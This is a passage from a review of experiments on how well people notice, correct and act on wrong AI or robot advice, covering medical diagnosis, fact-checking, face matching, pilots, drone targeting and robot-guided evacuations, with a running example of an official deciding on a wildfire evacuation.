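Few experiments separately measure whether people notice that an AI is wrong, find the right answer, and act on it. When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who establishes that the AI is wrong also knows the right answer, but when it has many, a person can be sure the AI is wrong without knowing which answer is right. Laboratory experiments are least useful for studying whether people act, because participants lose nothing by overruling the AI, while an official who wrongly overrules one may have to explain the decision to an inquiry.

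Even noticing an AI's error depends on what people think matters. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked participants to rate a simulated AI that highlighted anyone it detected near a railway. Participants knew the AI could not judge danger, but where people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most. An official might likewise forgive an AI for missing a small fire in an empty canyon, although the same fault could make it miss a fire beside a town.

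### Why people miss rare errors

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been searching for hours. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One cause is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they answer "no" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff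 (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that when the search was harder, many misses remained even though people could correct their answers.

People also demand stronger evidence for a rare event, which is partly reasonable. Suppose an official notices an oddity that is five times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. If half of the AI's advice is wrong, the chance that this advice is wrong is 83%. If only 1% of the AI's advice is wrong, the chance is about 5%, and an official who only wanted to be right as often as possible would ignore the oddity. But following wrong advice to wait could be disastrous and a call to the ridge takes two minutes, so a 5% chance is more than enough reason to call.

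*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which people did a flight task and a fuel task while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and more than 80% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all of the failures. An official running an evacuation has plenty of other work, and a good AI system is reliable nearly all the time, so the official may miss many of its errors.

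A less accurate AI is not safer just because people catch a larger share of its errors. If people miss 30% of errors when 1% of advice is wrong, they act on an error in 0.3% of cases. If they miss 7% when half the advice is wrong, they act on an error in 3.5% of cases. It is dangerous, though, to assume that an overseer who caught most errors in testing will catch the same share in use. In most of the experiments below, between a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the catch rates are probably higher than they would be with a more accurate AI.

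### Doctors whose AI stopped working

A reliable system can also fail suddenly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. They describe all 48 participants in their trial as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

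Participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten recordings with a picture of a different heartbeat, as a further sign that something had broken.

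Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. They would have scored 90% at the start by copying the AI, and 100% at the end by doing the opposite of its advice. When the researchers later asked about the experience, only six participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, but 18 said the system had changed when asked directly.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice. This form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice, gave no overall benefit. On the last ten recordings, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With groups of 24, chance alone would produce a gap that large in one block of recordings about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that answering first lowered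 accuracy.

Participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, and from the eleventh recording onwards they were more accurate than the final answers. Correction therefore failed when participants gave up right answers, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

Their belief in the 96% figure may explain why. If a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, a 96% accurate AI will disagree with the doctor on about 27% of recordings. The AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible. Once the AI is right only half the time, the doctor is right in 75% of disagreements but cannot tell from a single disagreement how accurate the AI is. Participants seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own classifications fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though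 their unaided accuracy held up.

Counting the doctor's disagreements with the AI might have helped more than reviewing each recording again. The doctor in this example would disagree with a failed AI on seven or eight of the last ten recordings. With a 96% accurate AI, the chance of seven or more disagreements in ten is under 1%. People could therefore notice that something had changed without knowing the right answers, as long as someone recorded the doctor's initial judgments.

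The AI in this trial failed faster and more completely than most real systems would, and participants had no patient to examine. Because the mismatched pictures appeared in the same block as the worst advice, Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two.

### Planted errors in diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

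NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

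Those averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points in each.

But the planted-error trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so some of the 28-point loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that trained doctors who could consult a language model scored 27.5 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. If good advice helped as much in the planted-error trial, doctors given bad advice scored about the same as they would have without AI. This is only a rough comparison, because the two trials used separate groups of doctors. The planted-error trial can't show how many doctors abandoned a diagnosis they would have got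 right.

Accuracy fell much more steeply in an experiment on mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%. Unless the mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, over-reliance probably caused most of the fall, since few radiologists would get four in five wrong by themselves.

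### Answering first, or asking for advice

Earlier results on cognitive forcing were more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that it reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of delaying AI advice and of showing it only on request. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, they could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so on 27% of the pairs. They followed advice they had requested more often than advice that appeared automatically, but made more mistakes on pairs where the AI was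 right and they had not asked for its answer. Overall accuracy did not change.

In another experiment, people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces. They asked for the score on 13% of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the AI, and on those pairs they followed the AI's answer less often. The scores did not make them more accurate.

In the most informative version, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time. The published figures imply that, when the two disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer in 59% of cases where it was right and 16% where it was wrong, so they were good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% when people saw the AI's answer from the start, but the difference could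 easily be due to chance.

This procedure gives no alert when the person's first answer is the same wrong answer as the AI's, which happened in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong. As a result, people ended up wrong in 38% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. When the AI was right, people using the procedure were wrong less often, in 4.3% of cases compared with 6.0%.

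Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This experiment suggests the opposite, because final answers improved where the AI was right and got worse where it was wrong. Each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each set of 40 pairs, so it is uncertain how much worse the answers got. An official who consults the AI only to check for disagreement would likewise not catch the error if both had overlooked the embers.

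### Explanations and evidence

Explaining why an AI gave its answer might help people catch more errors, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in three studies that used two kinds of task.

In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence without making them more accurate.

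Cohen and colleagues then gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of help with similar puzzles. The AI was right on six of every ten. People without help scored 25%, and those with any form of AI help scored between 54% and 61%. When the AI was wrong, people who got a written explanation chose the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. With groups this small, the differences between forms of help could be due to chance.

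The third study used logic questions from the American law-school admission test, and here explanations worked.

| Help with logic questions | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
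| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Copying the AI's answers would have scored 60%, and only the group given its explanations did better. Even that group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

The results probably differ because a reader can check an argument about a written passage line by line against the passage. An explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture, so it may make the reader more confident without exposing the mistake. The studies also used different AI models, and the one that explained the logic questions was newer, so better explanations could account for some of the difference.

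Another option is to show people the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, as part of work on amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. In one version of the experiment, workers had no help, and in nine others they saw different parts of this output. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the second AI was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time.

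People without help judged 69% of these sentences correctly. Those who saw search results and quotations scored 73%, and no other version produced a reliable improvement. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 62% without the evidence and 64% with it.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but left people less accurate than the unaided group when the AI was wrong. In another version, people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored both.

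Evidence did no harm partly because an AI can quote a useful source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues classified cases by the verdict, so some cases they counted as wrong may have contained good evidence. If the AI had also chosen misleading quotations, hiding its verdict might not have protected anyone. For example, an official who sees only the satellite images an AI selected can't spot a fire in an image it left out.

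People seem to want evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They most often named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when an explanation was available, and people who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanation. An explanation can therefore draw people away from the evidence that would expose its faults. Reading evidence also takes time. In trial sessions without a time limit, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim.

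In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each, instead of a single verdict. They chose the questions on which the model was least confident, covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

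The gain was 17.4 points on questions where the AI's preferred answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The AI was wrong on most of these questions, but about two-thirds of the total gain came from the ones it got right. People benefited mainly by adopting good answers, and showing them a second option did not reliably help them reject a bad one.

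### Confidence scores and track records

Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots showed that an AI's confidence scores help people most when the scores are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. But on the questions Xu and colleagues used, the AI was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

How people use confidence scores also matters. Jain and colleagues found that adding the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate where the AI was wrong, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. People still see the AI's verdict when its reported confidence is, for example, 60%.

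The AI's confidence was more useful for deciding who should judge each sentence. Jain and colleagues left the confident cases to the AI and gave the other 280 sentences to people, taking the majority answer of several people for each. Accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 89.3% when people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Xu and colleagues divided work in a similar way and gained only 0.4 points. In their study, the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions.

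Doctors may judge AI advice better when they also see a separate confidence rating for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors each judged six cases, with planted errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical confidence rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

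The published summary gives one score across all six cases, so it is unclear whether the doctors rejected more errors, accepted more good advice or both. The method also depends on the AI models making different mistakes. If all of them were trained on the same wrong fact, the light would be green even though the advice was wrong.

An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right in a particular case. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Showing people how well the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. The people whose decisions improved did not feel that they understood the system any better.

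An official would learn more from "right in four of the last ten fires with heavy smoke" than from "92% accurate", but a town's own records may not include ten such fires.

### Judging separately and sending disagreements to a third judge

All these remedies leave the person to decide whether the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure that avoids that decision. A person and an AI separately judge the same case. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

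The result is the same as a majority vote between two people and an AI, except that the second person has to work only when there is a disagreement. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The vote is then more accurate than the AI alone when

(h ÷ (1 − h))² > a ÷ (1 − a)

The vote beats any AI that is less than about 84% accurate if people are right 70% of the time, and any AI that is less than about 94% accurate if people are right 80% of the time. The vote improves accuracy less when people and AI make the same mistakes.

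Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer, false news headlines and predictions of rearrest. They paired answers people had given without AI and compared the results with answers people had given after seeing AI advice. Separate judging was better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by about 4.5 points overall. These data do not show whether the procedure works when people know they are part of it. A first judge might take less care if a second person can settle disagreements.

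Separate judging was about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

Stubbornness explains much of this pattern. When people had already answered and a correct AI disagreed, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A tie-breaker who had not already answered agreed with the correct AI in 71% of such cases. But when the AI was wrong, people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a new judge will frequently make the same mistake.

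The procedure needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled person, since the rest of the staff can handle the cases where human and AI agree. The procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a tie-breaker would be close to guessing and could add little.

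For an evacuation, a majority vote also gives too little weight to the harm from a missed fire. If the AI recommends waiting and two tired officials agree, the result is to wait, even if one of them thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster. Asking each official for a probability would preserve that information.

### Why reducing over-reliance can increase under-reliance

A remedy can make people more suspicious of all advice, or it can improve their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong. An overseer needs discrimination to do better than the AI.

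Suppose an official receives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right, and accepts 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. A general warning about AI makes the official more suspicious, and acceptance of right advice falls to 80%. Under the standard signal detection model, acceptance of wrong advice falls to about 33% if the official is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The official then rejects nearly two more wrong recommendations and nine more right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does at least about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

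That could well be true when the AI recommends waiting, but not when it recommends leaving.

The table shows how much several remedies changed accuracy, in percentage points. The comparisons and tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies. For logic questions, accuracy means choosing the correct option. The figures for faces are calculated from the published shares.

| Remedy and task | Compared with | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
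|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only after disagreement, faces | Advice from the start | +1.7 | −9.3 |
| Evidence without a verdict, facts | No help | +8.0 | +2.5, could be chance |
| Two likeliest answers, mixed questions | No help | +17.4 | +5.3, could be chance |
| AI's explanation, logic questions | AI's answer only | +26.7 | +20.0 |
| Probabilities, logic questions | AI's answer only | −7.5 | +7.5 |
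| Separate judging, ten sets of data | AI advice | +10.4 | −11.9 |

The results for probabilities are consistent with a general increase in suspicion, although groups of 20 are too small to be sure. Separate judging shows the opposite pattern, because a tie-breaker endorses more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The AI's explanations of logic questions did best because they let people judge whether the argument held up, which differed between right and wrong answers.

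### Why results differ by task

People's own ability at a task limits how well they can correct an AI's errors, even with better warnings. People who solve only a quarter of visual puzzles alone will seldom find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. Xu and colleagues' participants were in a similar position on many questions, since the AI outscored them by about 19 points on average.

Breaking a question into parts can help when the parts are easier to judge. Xu and colleagues had the AI divide each question, answer the parts and pass the ones it was least sure of to people. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose by 25 points for long reading passages and 10 points for fact-checking, but did not rise for spotting deception. The AI had divided the deception questions by conversation topic, and the researchers suspect that this left nobody asking whether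 a speaker was lying.

Practice also changes which kinds of AI help are useful. When Jain and colleagues tested their fact-checkers again later, people working without help had improved from 75% to 83% on the full set of sentences. The search results and quotations no longer gave them a reliable benefit on the hardest sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made them worse. Help that suits a new official could hinder an experienced one, so an agency would have to repeat its tests as staff improve.

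An evacuation decision combines several of these tasks. Checking whether a bridge is open takes seconds, but nobody can check at noon whether the wind will keep blowing from the west until six. The official can look at the evidence for the forecast, compare it with how similar forecasts turned out, and ask a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer. At the latest safe time to leave, the official still won't know whether the AI is right.

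## Simulated emergencies

An official at the last safe moment to order an evacuation must act on the AI's advice or overrule it, perhaps while tired, frightened and interrupted by phone calls. Desk experiments leave out most of these conditions. Some researchers have tried to recreate them by filling a building with smoke, closing an airport in a flight simulator, or giving doctors two minutes to decide whether an injured child needs blood.

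### A robot guide in a smoke-filled building

The best-known experiment of this kind is a mock fire that Robinette, Li and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Each of 26 participants followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. The robot went straight there for half of them, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. A hidden researcher was steering it, according to Georgia Tech's article *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

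While participants sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs, was in a different direction. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

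The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, with 16 more participants. In one version, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it was broken. In another, it was still standing where it had broken down when the alarm went off. In the most extreme version, it pointed six people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Two of them went that way, two waited beside the robot and two left by the door they had used before. Robinette told R&D World in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that, across all the versions, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit.

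These results are weaker evidence of over-reliance than they appear. Smoke filled the hallway participants had entered through, which gave them a good reason to accept directions to another exit. The robot's advice was plainly wrong only in the dark-room version, which had six participants, so the true share of people who would fail to leave safely could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The main experiment is better evidence that people ignored the robot's record, although 13 out of 13 people following the robot is still compatible with a true rate as low as 75%.

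### Why people followed it

Robinette and colleagues had not expected this and offered several explanations, listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Participants may have known that they were in no real danger. They may have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they couldn't finish the experiment otherwise. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

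Participants probably deferred to the robot partly because they believed the fire was fake. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. But people also defer to robots when they don't know that anyone is studying them. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited outside locked university dormitories and asked passers-by to let it in. When it posed as a food delivery robot, people who were alone let it in about 80% of the time. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. A wish to complete the experiment can't explain these results, but politeness might.

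Another possibility is that participants never compared the robot's directions with anything else. Many did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress narrows attention to the most obvious route. The low realism scores make fear a doubtful cause, but a brightly lit robot with moving arms could hold people's attention without frightening them. An AI recommendation in large type at the top of a screen might also hold the attention of an official who has not yet read the crew's report below it.

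People may also follow a poor guide because they have no better one. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had participants in online mazes decide whether to use a robot and then, after seeing how it did, whether to use it again. A bad first round cut the number who followed the robot by 30% when the reward for speed was a cash bonus, and by 50% when participants had to escape before their character died. Some of those who kept using a robot they distrusted said it was better than no guidance.

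The same group had also run the office emergency online before staging it with real smoke. Far fewer people in the online version followed a robot that had got lost. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that danger itself explains the difference, because people under threat are more willing to hand responsibility to a machine. That is possible, but the physical experiment also added a robot in the room, a loud alarm and experimenters nearby, and its participants mostly came from one university. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

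Other people's behaviour matters a great deal, at least in simulated emergencies. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner gave 480 online participants 40 seconds to leave a virtual office. Some saw a robot that led the way to an exit, and others saw robots that stood still and pointed. In half the versions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction.

| Robot's behaviour | Robot's earlier record | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
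|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No mistakes | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way | Got lost | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed | No mistakes | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed | Got lost | 19% | 3% |

When participants could follow a crowd instead, only 12% stayed with a robot that had got lost. This fits the idea that people follow a bad guide when they see no alternative. The crowd's movement was also evidence, since people who are running may know where the exit is. For an official, the equivalent of the crowd might be a neighbouring county that has already ordered its residents out.

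A well-timed message can persuade people to follow a robot again after it has made a mistake. Wagner's slides summarise online experiments with more than 1,600 people, in which a robot that had got lost offered an apology, a promise, an excuse or a fact about the exits. In one comparison, about 23% of people followed the robot when the message came early and about 70% when it came late, just before they chose an exit. Some messages, such as a promise to be a better guide next time, gave no evidence that the robot had improved. A language model can write a convincing apology for a false alarm in seconds, so an official should judge the model by its later forecasts.

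Physical tests have not settled whether people will follow a robot in an emergency. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that his group's attempts to confirm its on-screen findings with real robots had "mixed results". He knew of only one physical evacuation test by anyone else, in which a robot influenced about 12% of evacuees. The 2016 experiment is therefore not enough to conclude that nearly everyone will follow a robot in a fire.

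### Reversed decisions to fire a missile

The people in the smoke had little knowledge of their own to check the robot's directions against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who had some. Participants controlling a simulated armed drone saw photographs of eight targets for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each target as an ally or an enemy. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and had to remember whether the target was an ally or an enemy and choose whether to fire.

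A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants had two chances to change their minds while the robot added remarks such as "I hope you are right", but it never changed its view. The researchers had warned participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, and had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by drone strikes.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news release from Holbrook's university, reports that people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. These round figures aren't quite consistent. If the robot disagreed half the time, reversals at that rate would lower accuracy to about 57%. The robot would have had to disagree about three-quarters of the time for accuracy to fall to 50%. Either way,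 people gave up answers that were better than the advice, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their choice and felt more confident in it, even though the robot's agreement was random and gave no evidence that they were right. An official who already wants to wait could gain the same false confidence from an AI system that also recommends waiting.

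The design made the robot's advice very hard to resist. The photographs had vanished, so participants could not check their answers, and they never learned whether a decision had been right. If they thought the robot's memory was better than their own, changing their minds was reasonable, although the warning should have made them doubt the robot. The West Point cadets seldom changed their answers, but they had an image to look at and sometimes a guide to check it against, and their adviser did not keep talking. People changed their minds at similar rates whether the robot was a full-size android in the room or a box-like machine on a screen.

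*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that participants often questioned whether an AI could understand morality, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. These self-reports are weak evidence of how participants behaved, because the data analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the AI agent that had swayed most of their choices.

### Pilots choosing where to land

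Airline pilots are experts, other people's lives depend on them, and they can ask for more information. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) put 32 professional pilots through three simulated flights in which they had to choose another airport. All the pilots had a table showing the weather, runways and remaining fuel for nearby airports. One group of eight had only the table. A second group also got up to three recommended airports when the emergency began. For a third group, the system instead highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red throughout the flight. The last group got both the highlights and the recommendations.

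On one of the flights, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover would soon be full. The system did not factor in traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Help from the system | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
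|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic six times as often as those with only the table, but with groups of eight, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39. Zhang and colleagues tested only for an increase and found that chance would produce one this large 2% of the time. The figure is 4% if differences in either direction count. This is reasonable evidence that the recommendations did harm on this flight. The evidence that one form of AI help was safer than another is much weaker, because chance would produce a gap as large as six pilots against three about 30% of the time.

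The highlights influenced pilots even without a recommendation. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. The eight pilots who saw the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all, and seven of them chose Berlin. Pilots who saw the red also judged the runway safe, but many found the colour hard to ignore. A map that shades one part of a town red could influence an official in the same way.

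Only two pilots in the group with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both had at first set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. This supports forming a view before reading the advice. But both pilots chose to work this way, and pilots who do so may be more careful in general.

The mistake also happened without time pressure, when pilots had about an hour of flying left and took their time. On the most urgent flight, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The urgency made the decision simple, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest suitable airport. Those without AI help chose it almost as consistently as the rest. On a third flight, after an engine failure, pilots with any form of AI help decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than those without it. Pilots given only recommendations were no faster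 than those given only highlights, apparently because they spent the time they saved checking the recommendations.

Fewer real crews would probably have overlooked the traffic at Hanover, because airliners have two pilots and air traffic control would warn them that the airport was filling up. The researchers gave this warning only to pilots who asked. They also relied on pilots to think aloud, so they would have counted a pilot who considered the traffic silently as having missed it. The study measured whether pilots thought to ask, and a county official who doesn't ask about a closed bridge may have no one like a controller to warn them.

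### Doctors with two minutes to decide

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trained staff to judge 12 cases of injured children under time pressure. They based the cases on real patients and chose them because the decisions were hard. A voice described the child's condition while a clock counted down, and participants had about two minutes to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

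In three cases, participants had no AI help. In three others, a display collected the important findings as the voice reported them. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation once the voice had finished. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

About 56% of decisions were right without AI, and about 65% were right when people saw both the AI's findings and its recommendations. The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with both, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.7. Showing the findings alone did not reliably improve decisions. Neither kind of help slowed people down. As in many desk experiments, people did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the 75% they would have got right by following every recommendation.

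Under-reliance was the larger problem here. In a third of decisions, the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When participants who stayed had already answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they kept the wrong answer 51 times and changed to the right one 15 times. Wrong recommendations did little damage, as participants changed two right answers to wrong ones and kept 29.

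The recommendations probably did not produce the whole improvement. In cases with a recommendation, answers that participants settled on before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in cases with findings alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. About a third of this gap arises because early mistakes that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation are not counted among the early answers. The rest may be due to chance or easier cases.

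Timing explains much of what happened to the recommendations. Advice that arrives when a decision is nearly made can confirm or occasionally correct that decision, but a busy person may never read the advice. In an evacuation, a forecast that takes 40 minutes to run may arrive after an official has briefed the sheriff.

Mastrianni and colleagues also describe three desk experiments on time pressure, all with non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI's prediction at the start, and found that people with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong one. When Cao and colleagues showed the prediction after participants had given a first answer, those with less time were less likely to move towards it. People in a hurry therefore seem to stick with whichever view comes first. Swaroop and colleagues found that under time pressure, showing the advice first made people faster without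 making them noticeably less accurate. An official with minutes left may do well to look at the AI's forecast immediately, while one with two hours has time to write down an estimate first.

### Games about when to leave

Some simulations without AI measure what makes people evacuate. In *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation*, Carlson, Alderson and colleagues (2014) had volunteers play residents of a threatened community. The computer kept updating the probability that the disaster would strike, and players decided whether and when to leave for a shelter with limited space. More people left as the stated probability rose. A model in which the rate of leaving depended on the current probability reproduced the group's behaviour well across many scenarios.

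In a model of this kind, the share who have left also depends on how often people hear the warning. If a fraction h of those still at home leaves after each update, then after n updates the share who have gone is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

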